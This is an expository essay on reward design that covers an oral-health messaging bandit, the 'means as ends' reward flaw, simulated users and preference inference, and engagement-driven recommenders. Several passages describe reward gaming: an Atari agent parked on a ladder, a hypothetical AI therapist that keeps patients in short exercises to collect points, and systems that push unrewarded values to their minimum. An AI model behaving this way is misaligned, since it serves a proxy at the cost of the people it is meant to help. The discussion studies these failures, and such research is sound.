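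The researchers simulated trials with 72 users for three values of E (0.8, 0.5 and 0) and a range of penalty sizes, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They compared total brushing quality for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile. Having no penalty gave the worst result in every comparison. The best penalties were larger when users tired of messages more strongly. The team planned to set each penalty to 100 as a compromise between these cases, and to reconsider that value when more data came in.

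The simulation is good evidence that a cost term can help a bandit, but weaker evidence that this one suits real people. The simulated users tired of messages under exactly the conditions that the cost formula penalizes, so the reward correctly matched when they tired. Real people may tire when they get messages before 30% of sessions, or may mind the wording more than the number. The simulation couldn't show how well the cost term works in those cases.

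The tuning counted annoyance only through its effect on brushing. When users tired only slightly (E = 0.8), setting ξ₁ to zero gave the best average brushing, because extra messages to good brushers helped more than the mild tiring hurt. The experts had included the ξ₁ term because they thought good brushers get annoyed sooner. A team that tuned the reward for this case alone would have dropped the term, no matter how annoyed good brushers were.

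### The trial

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Researchers recruited 79 patients from dental clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles, and each took part for 70 days. As Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, the algorithm used the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how often they had recently received messages and whether they had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday, it updated its predictions with data from all participants. The higher the estimated probability that a message would increase the reward, the more likely the algorithm was to send one.

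All participants shared one prediction formula, so the algorithm couldn't learn that a particular person was unusually easy to annoy. When the researchers later re-simulated the trial to check this choice, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared formula and 69.4 seconds with a separate formula for each participant. Evidently, there was too little data per person for personal formulas to do better.

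The deployed reward had the form planned in 2022. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for R and C. It doesn't list the thresholds or the values of ξ₁ and ξ₂, and refers to a separate design document for details, so the planned values of 100 may have changed.

If the thresholds stayed as planned, most messages in the trial carried no penalty. Both parts of the formula require a recent message share above 50%, and the third quartile of that share was 45%, so the penalty could have applied at no more than a quarter of decision times. The quartile doesn't show whether the penalty discouraged frequent messages or the algorithm estimated little benefit from sending more anyway.

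The brushing data also show that messages could help most by getting people to brush at all. Participants scored zero at 48% of decision times, but when they did brush, they averaged 131 seconds, which is already more than dentists recommend. Someone who scores 131 each time they brush has to brush in about 85% of sessions for their average to exceed 111 seconds, the threshold for a good brusher in the cost formula.

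Trella and colleagues examined whether the algorithm had learned when messages help. They picked 16 situations and followed its estimate of the advantage of sending a message over the course of the trial. An estimate can drift upwards by luck, so for each situation they also ran the algorithm 500 times in a simulated trial where messages had no effect in that situation. They highlight three results:

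| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, about 28 seconds of recent brushing, messages 20% of the time, app not opened the day before | A message helps | Unlikely |
| Morning, about 100 seconds, messages 45% of the time, app opened | A message doesn't help | Unlikely |
| Morning, about 28 seconds, messages 45% of the time, app not opened | A message helps | Probably |

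The first two results fit the idea behind the cost term, since the message helped a poor brusher who had received few messages and didn't help a better brusher who had received more. But the situations also differ in time of day and app use, so they don't isolate the effect of too many messages. The algorithm estimates advantages in R, which includes the cost, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a message failed to improve brushing.

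An engineering fault ruined the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis. In smaller failures, the learning system went down in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones fell back on a message schedule that the app had saved in advance. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also describes an early fault that sent some participants blank schedules. The team recorded which participants and decision times it affected. If a fault makes the system record a message that never reached the phone, Ā rises and the next message may incur a burden cost even though the participant felt no burden from the missing one.

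Staff also checked whether the algorithm had assigned anyone a message at every decision time for a week, and found no such case. This check protects participants even if the cost term is badly tuned, much as a cap on discomfort would.

It is unclear whether the messages improved brushing overall. The 2024 paper on the trial left the planned analysis of brushing outcomes for later, and the 2026 paper is about monitoring. A copy of the trial's registry entry from May 2026, on the website Syfrah, lists only the study protocol as a related publication. The trial had no control group that went without the app, but the algorithm randomized its messages twice a day, so researchers can still estimate how a message affects the next brushing session.

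A larger trial does have a control group. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of its registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 230, with a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. According to another copy, Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, both groups get standard instruction and feedback for 19 weeks, and one also gets coaching through Oralytics. Comparing the groups can show whether the coaching works, but if everyone who gets coaching has the same penalty formula, it can't show whether the burden penalty was the right size.

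### When a means becomes an end

C adds an estimate of future brushing to a reward for present brushing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a similar mixture can go badly wrong. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. A woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that sees only her choice could conclude that she enjoys vegetables and never look for a healthier ice cream.

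In reinforcement learning terms, the mistake is to confuse a state's reward with its value, which also includes what the agent can expect to earn afterwards. Marklund and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on.
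- In the terminal-goal state, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 52, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 52 − 1 = 51 points in 102 steps, or 0.5 a step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns −1 a step, the worst possible result.

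The instrumental state nevertheless has a high value, because an agent in it no longer has to wait 100 steps. At 0.5 points a step, that makes it worth 50 points more than the common state. The terminal-goal state is worth 51.5 points more, by the same kind of calculation.

Now suppose the designer's reward consists of 95% true reward and 5% value. Setting the value of the common state to zero, the instrumental state earns

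0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 50 = 1.55

points a step, and the terminal-goal state earns about 52. A full round trip brings in about 53.5 points over 102 steps, or 0.52 a step. Staying in the instrumental state brings in 1.55. The agent that maximises this reward therefore stops one step short of the goal and stays there, with a true score of −1 a step.

In this example, a mixture with 3% value is enough to cause the failure. If the wait is 1,000 steps and M is 502, so that the best policy still earns 0.5 a step, 0.3% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for their three states, however small the share of value, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

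They identify two properties of an environment that make this failure likely. Some high-reward states are ones the agent can't visit often, and some high-value states that it can visit often have a reward well below average. The experiment participant who rewarded drinking in the Hungry Thirsty world ran into a similar problem, since the agent could drink at every step but had to walk to reach the food. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding only changes in value.

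People's judgments can unintentionally introduce the same mixture. Methods that learn a reward from comparisons between short clips, like the one for robot navigation in the last section, usually assume that people judge only what happens within each clip. But a person may prefer a clip because it ends with the robot close to its goal, and the method then learns that being close is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where people compare single moves from the same state and take the future fully into account, the reward learned from unlimited data is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

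This has happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first, then for longer. If a learned reward gives points for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist earns the most points by repeatedly asking the patient to resist for just one minute.

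The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect the problem to occur more widely but leave a general theorem for later work.

Oralytics is fairly safe from this failure. Its bandit doesn't plan ahead, so it can't act to stay in a high-reward state. Its cost term represents the difference in value between sending and not sending a message, not the value of a state. A planner could avoid the cost by never sending a message, but it wouldn't get a bonus for doing so. The environment also lacks the first property, because brushing sessions come twice a day and none can score more than 180. Even if the cost were so large that the app stopped sending messages, people would brush about as they would have without them.

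A burden term is more dangerous when the app has a rare and valuable request to make. Suppose the app can persuade a patient to have a dental check-up worth 50 points, after which the patient is tired of the app for 100 days. To prevent nagging, the designer adds 1 point for each day on which the patient isn't tired. Without discounting, making the request gains 50 points but loses 100, so a planner never makes it. This happens because check-ups can't happen often, while the app can easily keep the patient receptive and earn points every day, even though being receptive has no dental benefit in itself.

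This is a failure if the designer added the daily point only because the patient's goodwill makes the next request more likely to succeed, since the app preserves that goodwill but never makes another request. If a day without requests is itself worth a point to the patient, the point belongs in the true objective, and making no requests is the right policy.

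## Simulated users: can behaviour tell low motivation from high discomfort?

The Oralytics team tested its reward on simulated users and had to assume how they would react to messages. Researchers can also train a simulated user by reinforcement learning. The task reward then represents what a person wants, the penalty represents what they find tiring or unpleasant, and the trained agent shows how such a person might behave.

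Designers often have to infer why a user behaves a certain way. For example, a patient using an exercise app might skip the exercises for an injured shoulder. The patient may not care much about recovering, or may care a great deal but find the exercises too painful.

### A simulated arm with three reward terms

The button-pressing arm from the first section is a simulated user of this kind. At each step, Selder and colleagues give it the reward

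r = w₁ × bonus − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

The bonus is 1 when the arm completes the task and 0 otherwise. Four formulas for effort were compared. All of them penalize strong muscle signals, and three also penalize things such as jerky movement or sudden changes in torque.

The arm also needed both the bonus and the distance term in a pointing task, which required keeping its fingertip inside a floating sphere for half a second. With the bonus alone, it reached only spheres close to where it started, and with the distance term alone, it hovered at the edge of the sphere. With both terms and no effort penalty, it succeeded in at least 90% of trials. In a third task, following a moving sphere, the bonus alone was enough because the arm could earn it at every step, which also guided the arm towards the sphere.

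Success in the button task was less sensitive to the bonus weight than to the effort weight. Without an effort penalty, every bonus weight tested between 0.5 and 100 led to 100% success, although learning took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. At 0.25, the arm usually approached the buttons without pressing them. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, and above 10, three of the four effort formulas kept the arm from completing the task. One left the arm hanging, another made it rise without bending, and the third made it bend but struggle to reach the buttons.

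Selder and colleagues turned these results into guidelines, to be followed in order:

1. Include a term that guides the agent to the target, such as distance.
2. Include a bonus for completing the task.
3. Tune the bonus. If it ends the trial, raise it when the agent reaches the target but doesn't finish, and lower it when training takes too long. If the agent can earn it repeatedly, keep it small.
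4. Try without an effort penalty first, and add one only if the movement is unstable.
5. Balance effort against distance. Give effort less weight if the agent doesn't approach the target, and more if its movement is unstable.

They tested the guidelines on two other tasks. In the first, simulated hands typed on a keyboard. With a distance term and a bonus of 30, they got at most 10% of characters wrong after 2 million training steps. An earlier system needed 5 million steps and two-stage training to get below 10%. Leaving out either the distance term or the bonus raised the error rate above 75%. In the second task, the arm used a joystick to park a toy car. The reward had a small bonus and two distance terms, one from finger to joystick and one from car to parking space. With this reward, the arm parked the car in all 10 test episodes. It parked it in 40% of episodes without the bonus and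 in none without the distance terms.

Both checks support the first two guidelines well but provide little evidence about effort. The researchers trained no parking agent with an effort penalty, and adding one to the typing reward still gave error rates below 20%. They also judged how natural the movements looked partly from videos, which they acknowledge is subjective. Even so, a designer who wants to study tiredness can't leave effort out. *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models* (2026) uses the same three kinds of reward term, with 5 points for each button press and an effort penalty taken from a model of muscle fatigue.

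The tolerance for different weights makes a simulated user easier to build, but it also makes the reward harder to infer from behaviour. If bonus weights of 0.5 and 100 both lead to perfect success, we can infer almost nothing about the bonus weight from that success. We can't infer the effort weight from speed either, because arms trained without an effort penalty weren't consistently faster than arms trained with one.

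Even an exact record of behaviour could not always distinguish low motivation from high discomfort, because only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. A user whose effort weight is ten times higher therefore has the same best policy as one whose bonus and distance weights are both ten times lower. Selder and colleagues saw something like this in the moving-sphere task, where very high effort weights and very low distance weights led to similar failures.

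### A patient who weighs exercise against recovery

In *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2023) model a user's decisions simply enough to calculate by hand. Their example is a patient with an injured shoulder, whose progress is a row of positions with full recovery at the end. Each day the patient either exercises, which may move them one position forward, or skips the session, which may lead them to give up for good with probability d. The patient never moves backwards.

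Five quantities describe the patient:

- B, the burden of one exercise session, normally a negative number
- G, the reward for recovering
- D, the value of giving up, which may be positive or negative
- γ, the discount factor
- p, the chance that the patient thinks a session has of bringing progress, which may differ from the true chance

Suppose the patient is δ steps from recovery. Future rewards shrink by a factor q for every step still to be made, because progress takes time:

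q = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Shin and colleagues' condition for exercising then simplifies to

G × q^δ/γ + B × (1 − q^δ)/(1 − γ) > dD / (1 − γ(1 − d))

The first term is the value of recovery from the current state, and the second is the total burden of reaching recovery, with later sessions discounted. The right side is the value of skipping every session until the patient gives up.

The paper's default patient has G = 10, B = −1, D = 0, γ = 0.6 and p = 0.6, so q is about 0.47. Two steps from recovery, the goal is worth 3.7 and the burden is 1.9, so the patient exercises. Three steps away, the goal is worth 1.8 and the burden is 2.2, so the patient skips. A patient who starts three steps away makes no progress without help and eventually gives up.

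When D = 0, the right side is zero, so only the ratio of G to the size of B matters. At the default γ and p, the patient exercises one step from recovery if the ratio is above 1.7, two steps away if it is above 5.2, and three steps away if it is above 12.6.

This makes it easy to construct different patients who behave identically. The default and short-sighted patients below use settings from the paper, and the others change one setting each:

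| Patient | G | B | γ | p | Exercises when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 or 2 steps away |
| Weakly motivated | 5 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 step away |
| Heavily burdened | 10 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 step away |
| Short-sighted | 10 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 step away |
| Doubtful | 10 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 step away |

The weakly motivated patient and the heavily burdened patient both have a ratio of 5, so they make the same choice at every distance from recovery. The other two patients behave the same way for reasons unrelated to how much they want to recover or how much the exercises hurt. No one could distinguish the four from a record of sessions done and skipped, however long the record.

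The cause still matters when deciding how an app should help. Shin and colleagues suggest showing patients graphs of their progress to make them more confident that exercise works. When both patients are two steps from recovery, the graphs could persuade the doubtful one but not the short-sighted one, who would skip the session even if progress were certain.

### What would tell the patients apart

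The patients behave alike only as long as their situation stays the same. Suppose a clinic can change one thing at a time:

| Change | Weakly motivated | Heavily burdened | Short-sighted | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convince the patient that p is 0.6 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Exercises within 2 steps |
| Add 1 point to the reward for recovering | Within 2 steps | Within 2 steps | No effect | No effect |
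| Halve the burden of each session | Within 2 steps | Within 2 steps | No effect | Within 2 steps |
| Pay 1.5 points for each session | At any distance | Within 3 steps | At any distance | At any distance |

Each patient shows a different pattern of responses to the four changes, so the full pattern identifies the patient. Only the payment separates low motivation from high discomfort. It exceeds the weakly motivated patient's burden of 1, which makes exercising worthwhile however far off recovery is, but it is less than the high-discomfort patient's burden of 2.

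Reducing the burden by a fixed amount would separate these two patients. If free transport to the clinic removes 0.7 points of burden, the weakly motivated patient starts exercising three steps away and the heavily burdened patient two steps away. Halving the burden doesn't separate them because it doubles the ratio for both.

However, the payment and the transport can tell the two patients apart only if each is worth the same number of points to both. Suppose the heavily burdened patient is poorer, and a payment worth 1.5 points to the other patient is worth 3 points to her. She then exercises at any distance too, and the difference disappears. The size of a point is arbitrary, so a patient with G = 5 and B = −1 can also be described by G = 10 and B = −2, using points half as large. "Low motivation" and "high discomfort" therefore differ only relative to some third thing, such as money.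 A clinic can find out how much it must pay a patient to do a session, but comparing two patients' discomfort requires an assumption about what money is worth to each.

Paying patients may also change what the payment is meant to measure. If Deci and Ryan are right about prizes, a patient who liked the exercises may find them more of a chore after the clinic starts paying.

The clinic could ask patients how much the exercises hurt and how much they want to recover, or ask them to choose between imaginary treatment plans, as researchers do with car trips. A patient who says "I'd do it every day if it didn't hurt" is blaming pain rather than low motivation, which the clinic couldn't learn from a skipped session alone. But people may play down pain or exaggerate their motivation to a physiotherapist. One person's 7 out of 10 may also be another's 4, which is the problem of units again.

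A sensor might show that one patient's muscles work much harder than another's in the same exercise. That would be evidence of a heavier physical burden, but it wouldn't show how unpleasant the patient finds the strain. The four effort formulas for the simulated arm also measure different things, so someone has to decide which, if any, corresponds to discomfort. Shin and colleagues leave open which survey questions, cognitive tasks or sensor readings could reveal a user's B, G, γ and p.

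### Any behaviour fits any preferences

All these tests assume that patients plan in the way the model describes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the problem of inferring preferences without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both R and the planner from it.

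Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy no matter what the person wants. For example, two explanations correctly predict that a patient will exercise every day. She may want to recover and plan well, or she may want to stay injured and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.

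The obvious response is that the second explanation is far-fetched and that an observer should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. By that measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
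- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always does it.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation is longer because it must also include which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite.

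The theorem about arbitrary planners is sound. The claim about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones, citing as evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. But even if the absurd explanations are only about as simple as the sensible ones, simplicity can't rule them out.

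More observation doesn't help either, because a planner can prescribe any behaviour in any new situation. If the patient who supposedly wants to stay injured starts exercising more when the clinic pays her, the observer can conclude that she dislikes money and is bad at avoiding it. People would reject this conclusion only because they make assumptions about what others want and how competently they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that any method for inferring preferences needs some.

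The process behind a choice may provide further evidence. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the names in the program mean what they appear to mean, and the parts of a brain have no such names. Readings from a patient's brain or muscles also need interpretation.

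### How much the assumptions can recover

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the theorem and ask which modest assumptions might get around it. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the person could still want the opposite of what they seem to want in every task. So Shah and colleagues also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

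The assumption that behaviour is near-optimal rules out the patient who wants to stay injured, but it doesn't separate the four patients in the tables, since each makes the best choice given their own burden, discount factor and beliefs. Knowing the reward in some tasks is more promising, because the clinic could watch a patient do paid tasks with known rewards, estimate her patience, and use the estimate to interpret her exercise record. However, Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Her choices about money may therefore be a poor guide to how she weighs pain now against recovery later.

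They tested both approaches by training a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was so much less accurate than an exact planning calculation that the errors outweighed this benefit. They recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that people's biases can even help an observer infer their reward function, if the observer knows about them. They simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and calculated how confidently an observer could pick out the true one. Eight of the nine planners they compared were biased, and all but one of those biases, at the right strength, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. For example,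 a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not he likes to go fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if he likes speed and stays put if he doesn't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals what he wants.

The same study found that a wrong assumption about the bias can be worse than no inference at all. Suppose an app uses γ = 0.6 and G = 10 for everyone, including the short-sighted patient. When she exercises only when she is one step from recovery, the app estimates the burden of each session at between 1.9 and 6, although it is actually 1. It then halves the exercises, which has no effect on her. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out for the standard models of behaviour exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined and how far a person can depart from the model before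 the inference fails.

Varied situations narrow down the reward if the model of planning is right. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) credits Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with a 2021 analysis of how combining several environments, as the clinic's changes do, reduces the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) also infers the discount factors by comparing several experts, and reports that both the reward and the discount factors are identifiable in many applications. But it assumes that all the experts share one reward function, which may suit doctors treating the same condition but doesn't suit patients whose motivation and discomfort the clinic wants to compare.

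An app doesn't have to choose between two explanations of a skipped session if the same help is best under both. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) extends the patient model and defines two models of a person as equivalent if the same policy for helping is best for both. But the best policy sometimes differs, as in an example with two equally short-sighted patients (γ = 0.1). For the patient with a heavy burden, the best policy is to do nothing until the last step before recovery and then encourage him to think about the future. If the burden is light, it is best to reduce it from the start.

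Nofshin and colleagues' app estimates each person's parameters from how they respond to its help, so it runs experiments like the clinic's while in use. They tested it on simulated people who differed from its model in 12 ways. When the differences were small, it beat every alternative in 9 of the 12 tests. When the burden varied randomly from day to day, as it might with mood, the app had no advantage, and even a helper with full information about the person did poorly. The researchers suggest recording things that predict burden, such as mood. They haven't verified the model with real people, and the model leaves out people's tendency to tire of repeated prompts, which the burden cost in Oralytics was meant to capture.

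They also say that such an app should serve only people who already have a long-term goal and must not change that goal. To respect this limit, the app has to tell low motivation from high discomfort, which it can't do from behaviour alone. Making the exercises less painful helps a patient who badly wants to recover. If she skips them because recovery doesn't matter much to her, an app that makes her want it more has changed her goal.

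## Recommender systems: engagement against reported satisfaction

A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees next, usually has to learn from behaviour that is hard to interpret. Someone may watch a video to the end because it is good, or because they are waiting for something the title advertised but the video never shows. A skipped exercise session is just as hard to interpret, since it can mean low motivation or high discomfort.

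Platforms use the term engagement for behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and replies. *BPR* (2012), which presents a method for learning rankings from this kind of data, explains that the data is appealing because software records it automatically and almost every information system already has it, whereas users have to make an effort to rate something.

Watch time doesn't record whether the viewer found a video misleading or learned something useful. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared behaviour with survey answers for more than two million interactions on a commercial platform. Higher-rated items had a higher median completion ratio (the share of the item that people watched or read), but people who completed the same share of an item often gave very different ratings.

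### Predicting the answers nobody gave

Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google added satisfaction to the reward of a recommender that already used reinforcement learning. The recommender's state summarizes what the user has recently watched or read, plus context such as time of day and device type. Its action is the item it recommends. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

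To measure satisfaction, the platform asks users to rate an item from their recent history on a scale of 1 to 5. It can't ask about every item without annoying users, and they answer only about 2% of the surveys, so only one engagement signal in thousands comes with a rating. If the reward included satisfaction only where a rating exists, it would almost always be the same as engagement alone.

The researchers therefore trained an imputation network to fill in the missing answers. It predicts the probability that a person would have rated an item 4 or 5, which user studies had shown to mean "satisfied". The network shares the recommender's internal descriptions of users and items, because the recommender has far more data to learn them from. Survey answers train only the network's own layers, so they can't distort the shared part. The recommender starts with engagement as its only reward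 and switches to the combined reward once the imputation network is properly trained.

Most survey answers were favourable, so a poor network could predict that everyone is satisfied with everything. In offline tests, predictions were best when each unfavourable answer counted three or five times as much as a favourable one. The researchers then corrected the predicted probabilities to match the real frequencies. An item's identity predicted satisfaction better than the time a person spent on it, and using both was better still.

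User information alone worked as well as all the item information, and combining the two worked best. The network may therefore be partly learning how generously each person rates things in general, which doesn't help the recommender choose between two videos for that person.

### A new objective under the name of shaping

The reward for a recommendation is

r = e × p if p > 0.75, and r = 0 otherwise

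where e is the engagement reward and p is the predicted probability that the person is satisfied. Suppose the engagement reward is the number of seconds watched, and the recommender can choose between two videos:

| Video | Seconds watched | p | Engagement only | e × p | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 54 |

Multiplying by p isn't enough to make the recommender prefer video B, but the threshold is. Similarly, in the live tests, the new reward without a threshold reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

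We can write the formula e × p as e − e × (1 − p), which is a task reward minus a discomfort penalty. The penalty is the engagement multiplied by the probability of dissatisfaction, so it is larger for a disappointing long video than for a disappointing short one. Below the threshold, the penalty cancels the whole engagement reward. It never makes the reward negative, so a video the person hated earns the same as one they ignored.

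The threshold could also treat people unequally. If someone rarely gives anything a 4, the network may score every item below 0.75 for them. The recommender would then get no reward from anything they watched and would learn little about their taste.

Christakopoulou and colleagues call their method reward shaping, in the broad sense of building domain knowledge into the reward. It isn't shaping in the strict, potential-based sense, because it changes the objective so that even a fully trained recommender will prefer B to A. The researchers want that change, but they set the threshold by looking at the distribution of survey answers and predictions, which doesn't measure how much viewing time users would give up to avoid a disappointing video.

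### The live experiment

Several candidate generators on the platform nominate items, and a separate ranking model picks the final list. Christakopoulou and colleagues changed the reward of one generator and compared it with the same generator trained on engagement alone. The experiment ran for over a month on randomly assigned users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
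| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| 5-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| 1- and 2-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two measures showed statistically significant changes, but both combine actual behaviour with satisfaction predicted by another model. Although that model is separate from the imputation network and uses quite different inputs, it also predicts survey answers, so both models miss anything important that the survey misses. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence because the imputation network was not trained on them. The effects may be small partly because the ranking model, which the researchers didn't change, still determined the final recommendations.

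TikTok uses survey predictions differently. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a user would say, for example, that they dislike a video or find it sexually suggestive. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds it to the scores for actions such as likes and follows. With negative weights on the complaints, this ranking formula has the form T − w × D, although it isn't a reinforcement learning reward. A video that scores high enough on everything else can therefore rank highly despite a high probability of dislike, which the 0.75 threshold would prevent. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

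### Meta's account of its Reels surveys

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar change to the company's short-video feed. Every day, Meta asks a random sample of users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It weights the ratings to correct for people who don't respond, and trains a small model on top of its main ranking model to predict the ratings. Meta uses these predictions to move videos modestly up or down the ranking.

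Meta says that its earlier rules for identifying users' interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they picked as matches were matches according to users. The new model reached 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta's post gives no margins of error for these figures.

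Satisfaction and engagement rose together in this test, so it doesn't show what Meta would do if they conflicted. Meta reports that every use of the survey model improved its main measure of user retention. If retention is its ultimate goal, satisfaction belongs in the ranking only as a means to it, and a video that people regret watching would carry no penalty unless it drove them away. Oralytics had the same gap with users who resented its messages but kept brushing.

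### What people say they want from a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. Around that time, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

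The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
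| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. But people surveyed liked its tweets only slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, and liked its political tweets less. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. The engagement ranking also influences whom people follow, so the chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline.

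More recent work on X suggests the same. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values they wanted their feed to express, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a newer study that also found that X prioritizes engagement.

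Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

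Even a perfect measure of the reader's satisfaction leaves out other people the feed affects. The people insulted in a tweet may care how widely it spreads, but a reward based only on readers' answers gives their discomfort no weight. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that downranked toxic posts and extremely active posters. Exposure to toxic content fell, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

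### What happens to a value the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes rewards that omit something people value. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources, such as users' attention and screen space. The reward increases with some attributes and ignores at least one, and the system keeps raising its reward as far as the resources allow.

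Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher.

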